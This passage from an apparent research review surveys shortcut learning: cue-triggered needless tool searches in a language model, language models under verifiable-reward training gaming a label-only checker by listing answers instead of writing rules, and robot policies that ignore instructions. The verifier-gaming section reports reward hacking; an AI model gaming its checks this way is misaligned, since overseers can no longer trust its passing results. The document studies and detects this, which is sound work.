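The irrelevant instruction about tags reduced accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6% on the same GSM8K problems. Before reinforcement learning it had made almost no difference (90.0% and 89.0%), so the model became worse at ignoring it during training. The search rate rose by less than accuracy fell, so pointless searches probably don't explain the whole loss.

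Programming cues planted in the maths problems had little effect on how often the model used Python for factual questions. The researchers suggest that the model links a cue to a tool only once it uses that tool well. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on maths. When the researchers swapped the cues, programming cues in factual questions raised the search rate on maths by at most 3.5 percentage points, so the cue's meaning mattered too. The model must have learned from pretraining that a web index is related to searching, and reinforcement learning apparently turned that association into a habit.

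The effect faded as the cue became less reliable. With the tag instruction, searches on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points when every cued training question was factual, 12.1 when 90% were, 11.7 when 80% were, and zero when 70% were. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. One likely reason for the difference is that a CoinRun agent loses reward when it misses the coin, while an unnecessary search often doesn't reduce the reward.

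The researchers therefore made it cost something. Another language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the reward became

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5 \times \text{number of unnecessary calls}$$

A right answer with two needless searches now earned 0, the same as a wrong answer with none. Search rates on cued maths problems fell to 0.3% or less, without a loss of accuracy. But the published results for this reward cover only maths, where the judge would reject almost any search. A model that had learned never to search on maths problems would do just as well as one that had learned to search when necessary.

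### A rule or a list of answers

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. The tasks describe some trains and their cars, and label each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

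A model can also list the trains' directions, as in "train 0 goes east". A checker that only compares labels accepts both this list and the rule about red cars. To tell them apart, Helff and colleagues use isomorphic perturbation testing (IPT). Their program renames every train and car, leaves colours and other properties unchanged, and checks the same answer again. The rule still works, but the list fails because there is no longer a train 0. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

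The model never receives the renamed task, so the new name can't confuse it or make the task harder. This avoids the main difficulty with modified Atari games, where a lower score may have several causes.

Each model attempted 250 tasks at each of four levels. The table shows the number of shortcuts for each model and the share of the hardest tasks it solved with a genuine rule.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks solved |
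|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Eight models without this training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–14% |

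Of the eight models tested, those without this training took no shortcuts, as the paper's summary says. The summary also says that models with the training do take shortcuts, but two of the three Olmo models had it and took none. The third, Olmo 3.1, took shortcuts and had trained for longer. Helff and colleagues also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

GPT-5 nano listed the trains instead of giving a rule in 368 of its 1,000 answers, yet it found a genuine rule for 99% of the basic tasks. It can evidently infer rules and resorts to lists when the rule is too hard to find, so its shortcuts are poor evidence that it lacks the concept of a rule. Difficulty does not explain why the Atari agents failed on simplifications, because the changed games were easier.

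A controlled experiment shows that the checker can cause the behaviour. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the label checker and one with the renaming checker. With the label checker, the rewards under the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renaming checker, they stayed together. In Pong, too, a simpler rule earned the same reward as the intended one, so training did not favour the intended rule.

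### Robots that recognise the scene and ignore the instruction

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Most learn by imitation. People or planning programs record demonstrations, and the network learns to reproduce the demonstrated movement in each situation. This training uses no reward, so testing these policies helps show whether brittleness is specific to reinforcement learning.

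*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies trained by imitation on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded episodes from many separate datasets. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three policies instead reached for a Coke can. Reaching for a Coke can is a task that occurs only in a different part of the collection.

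The researchers reproduced the problem with a real robot arm and π0, a pretrained vision-language-action model. Half of the new demonstrations showed one task filmed from camera position A, and the other half showed a second task filmed from position B. When the researchers asked for the second task with the camera at position A, the robot tended to do the first task instead. It succeeded at the second task in 20% of these tests.

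Their theory measures how strongly an irrelevant factor $v$, such as the camera position, goes together with a relevant one $u$, such as the instruction. For two equally large datasets that share no values of either factor, the measure is

$$\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

$H$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a factor, and $I$ is the number of bits of information that one factor gives about the other. $C$ is the sum of the entropies of both factors within each dataset. With one camera position and one task per dataset, $C$ is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common positions and four equally common tasks per dataset, every entropy is 2 bits, so $C$ is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3.

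But the camera position still identifies a scene's dataset with certainty, and $I$ is 1 bit in both cases. More variety makes the cue a smaller part of what the network has to learn, while overlap between the datasets makes the cue unreliable. The experiments fit this reading. After the team added a third object filmed from both positions, success rose from 20% to 75% and the robot stopped taking the shortcut. In a simulation, giving each task its own camera position increased the number of positions from two to ten, but each position still identified the task, and success in the crossed tests fell to zero.

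The data are only part of the explanation. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs by imitation on the same two simulated tasks, each filmed from a different angle. They then swapped the angles and counted how often the robot attempted the task that it had seen from that angle in training instead of the one in the instruction.

| Policy | Success | Followed the view | Success after scrubbing | Followed the view after scrubbing |
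|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 48% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 28% |
| MiniVLA | 0% | 100% | 26% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 10% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language network | 4% | 45% | 64% | 0% |

SmolVLA never followed the view but still succeeded in only 10% of the tests, so something else must have gone wrong.

Gerigk and colleagues blocked information from the image or the instruction at individual layers. The misleading view influenced the early layers of all three networks they examined. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this, but in π0 the correction was weak.

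The proposed remedy, "scrubbing", trains a small classifier to predict the task from the image features while training the vision part of the network to make the classifier fail. This makes the image an unstable guide to the task, so the policy relies more on the instruction. Results varied between training runs, and one of the three π0.5 runs still followed the view about 90% of the time. Probes trained afterwards could still predict the task from the image features. The networks had kept this information but mostly stopped using it to choose actions, so a successful probe would not have revealed which policies took the shortcut.

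### Moving the objects, the camera and the words

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its standard test repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes in where the objects start, much as the usual Atari test repeats the training game. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) made larger changes and tested three VLAs trained by imitation: OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. Success rates above 90% on the standard test often fell to zero when objects moved or the task changed slightly. π0.5 did best, succeeding 38% of the time on one group of tasks after the objects moved.

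The robot's movements help explain the failures. When the researchers moved an object, the arm still went to the object's usual place. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm closed on empty air where the bottle normally stood. The 2017 Breakout experiment lacks this kind of evidence, because nobody reported whether the agent with the raised paddle was aiming for the old row.

The robots also picked up the salad dressing when the instruction was a string of random letters. That test is less convincing, because no response to a meaningless instruction is clearly right, and doing the familiar task is a reasonable guess.

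Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer version of this test in *LIBERO-Plus*. They asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robots still tended to fetch the original object. The team also tested ten policies on seven other kinds of change. The table gives success rates for four of them.

| Change | OpenVLA (imitation) | OpenVLA-OFT (imitation) | π0 (imitation) | RIPT-VLA (with reinforcement learning) |
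|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| Camera position | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% | 58.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% | 36.7% |
| Wording | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% | 87.9% |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% | 90.4% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

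Some of the camera changes are hard to call minor, since the camera could move to twice its usual distance. Recolouring River Raid, or the robot's table in the experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues, ruined the performance of agents that had learned from scratch, whereas three of these four VLAs kept most of their performance with a new background. This may be partly because of a camera on the wrist, which captures little of the room. Some policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of tests with the main camera blacked out.

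The good scores on reworded instructions are misleading. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with a real one. Rewording had little effect because the model hardly used the instruction. PPO's results in Breakout were similar, since recolouring the bricks made little difference to an agent that hardly used them.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

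In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training directly. Starting from OpenVLA, they trained one policy on 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner and another with PPO after a brief warm-up on 140 demonstrations. The robot had to put an object on a plate, and PPO's reward was 0.1 for holding the right object and 1 for placing it. Both kinds of training varied the table's appearance, the object and the starting positions.

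The PPO policy was also better at the original task, so the table includes each policy's loss relative to its own base performance.

| Test | Imitation | PPO | Relative loss, imitation | Relative loss, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 78% | 94% | – | – |
| New table | 72% | 84% | 8% | 10% |
| Strong image noise | 51% | 67% | 35% | 29% |
| New objects | 45% | 71% | 42% | 24% |
| New wording | 67% | 89% | 14% | 5% |
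| New positions | 57% | 81% | 27% | 14% |
| New starting pose | 34% | 80% | 57% | 15% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 29% | 75% | 63% | 21% |

PPO's advantage was greatest where the robot had to adjust its movements, and small or absent when only the image changed. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many mistakes a policy makes while learning by trial and error, which it can learn to correct. The planner's demonstrations follow similar paths and show no recovery from mistakes. The comparison covers one simulated task, and human demonstrations might have included more recoveries. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that trial-and-error training requires far more resources.

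RIPT-VLA seems to contradict this result. It scored 68.4% overall on the finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark, slightly below the 69.6% of OpenVLA-OFT, which learned only by imitation. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues varied the scenes during training, while RIPT-VLA practised on standard LIBERO, where the scenes are nearly fixed, as in an Atari game. If so, trial and error makes a policy more robust only to the kinds of difficulty it meets while learning.

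### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining alone can make a policy much more robust. *TBD-VLA* (2026) reports LIBERO-Plus scores for the same robot policy with and without large-scale pretraining. Pretraining raised success by 58 percentage points when the camera moved, 28 with image noise and 25 with reworded instructions. It helped less when the lighting changed, because the policy without pretraining already succeeded in 77% to 99% of those tests, depending on the group of tasks.

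But pretraining does not reliably prevent shortcuts. Gerigk and colleagues trained SmolVLA, with and without pretraining on robot movements, on two tasks that each had their own background colour. When they swapped the colours, the version without this pretraining followed the background every time, and the version with it never did. But π0 followed the background every time despite extensive pretraining on robot data.

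Scores have risen quickly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, with π0.5 about two points behind, although changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements remain difficult. Some high scores come from policies trained on LIBERO-Plus data. *MemoryVLA++* (2026), for example, scored 73.1% zero-shot and 82.7% with such data in its training. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark, compares each policy's performance with its own performance on unmodified tasks, as the performance-change formula does for Atari.

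*Game-TARS* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent pretrained on text, images and more than 20,000 hours of recorded play. It reports that the agent plays unseen 3D web games nearly as well as people playing them for the first time. We can't tell from this result which concepts carried over, because a new game changes much more at once than a raised paddle does, and the earlier games may have contained similar objects.

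*RageVLA* (2026) describes another approach, ASPIRE, in which a language model writes and debugs a program for each task, using separate software for perception and motion planning. ASPIRE reportedly has a high success rate on LIBERO-PRO's changes of position and task, where the imitation-trained policies failed. It resembles Schema Networks, which were also given objects already identified and made a new plan for each layout, and it is close to the hybrid that Marcus recommended in 2018. A program that gets the bottle's position from the perception software will work wherever the bottle stands, so we can explain its success without appealing to what reinforcement learning taught the model about bottles.
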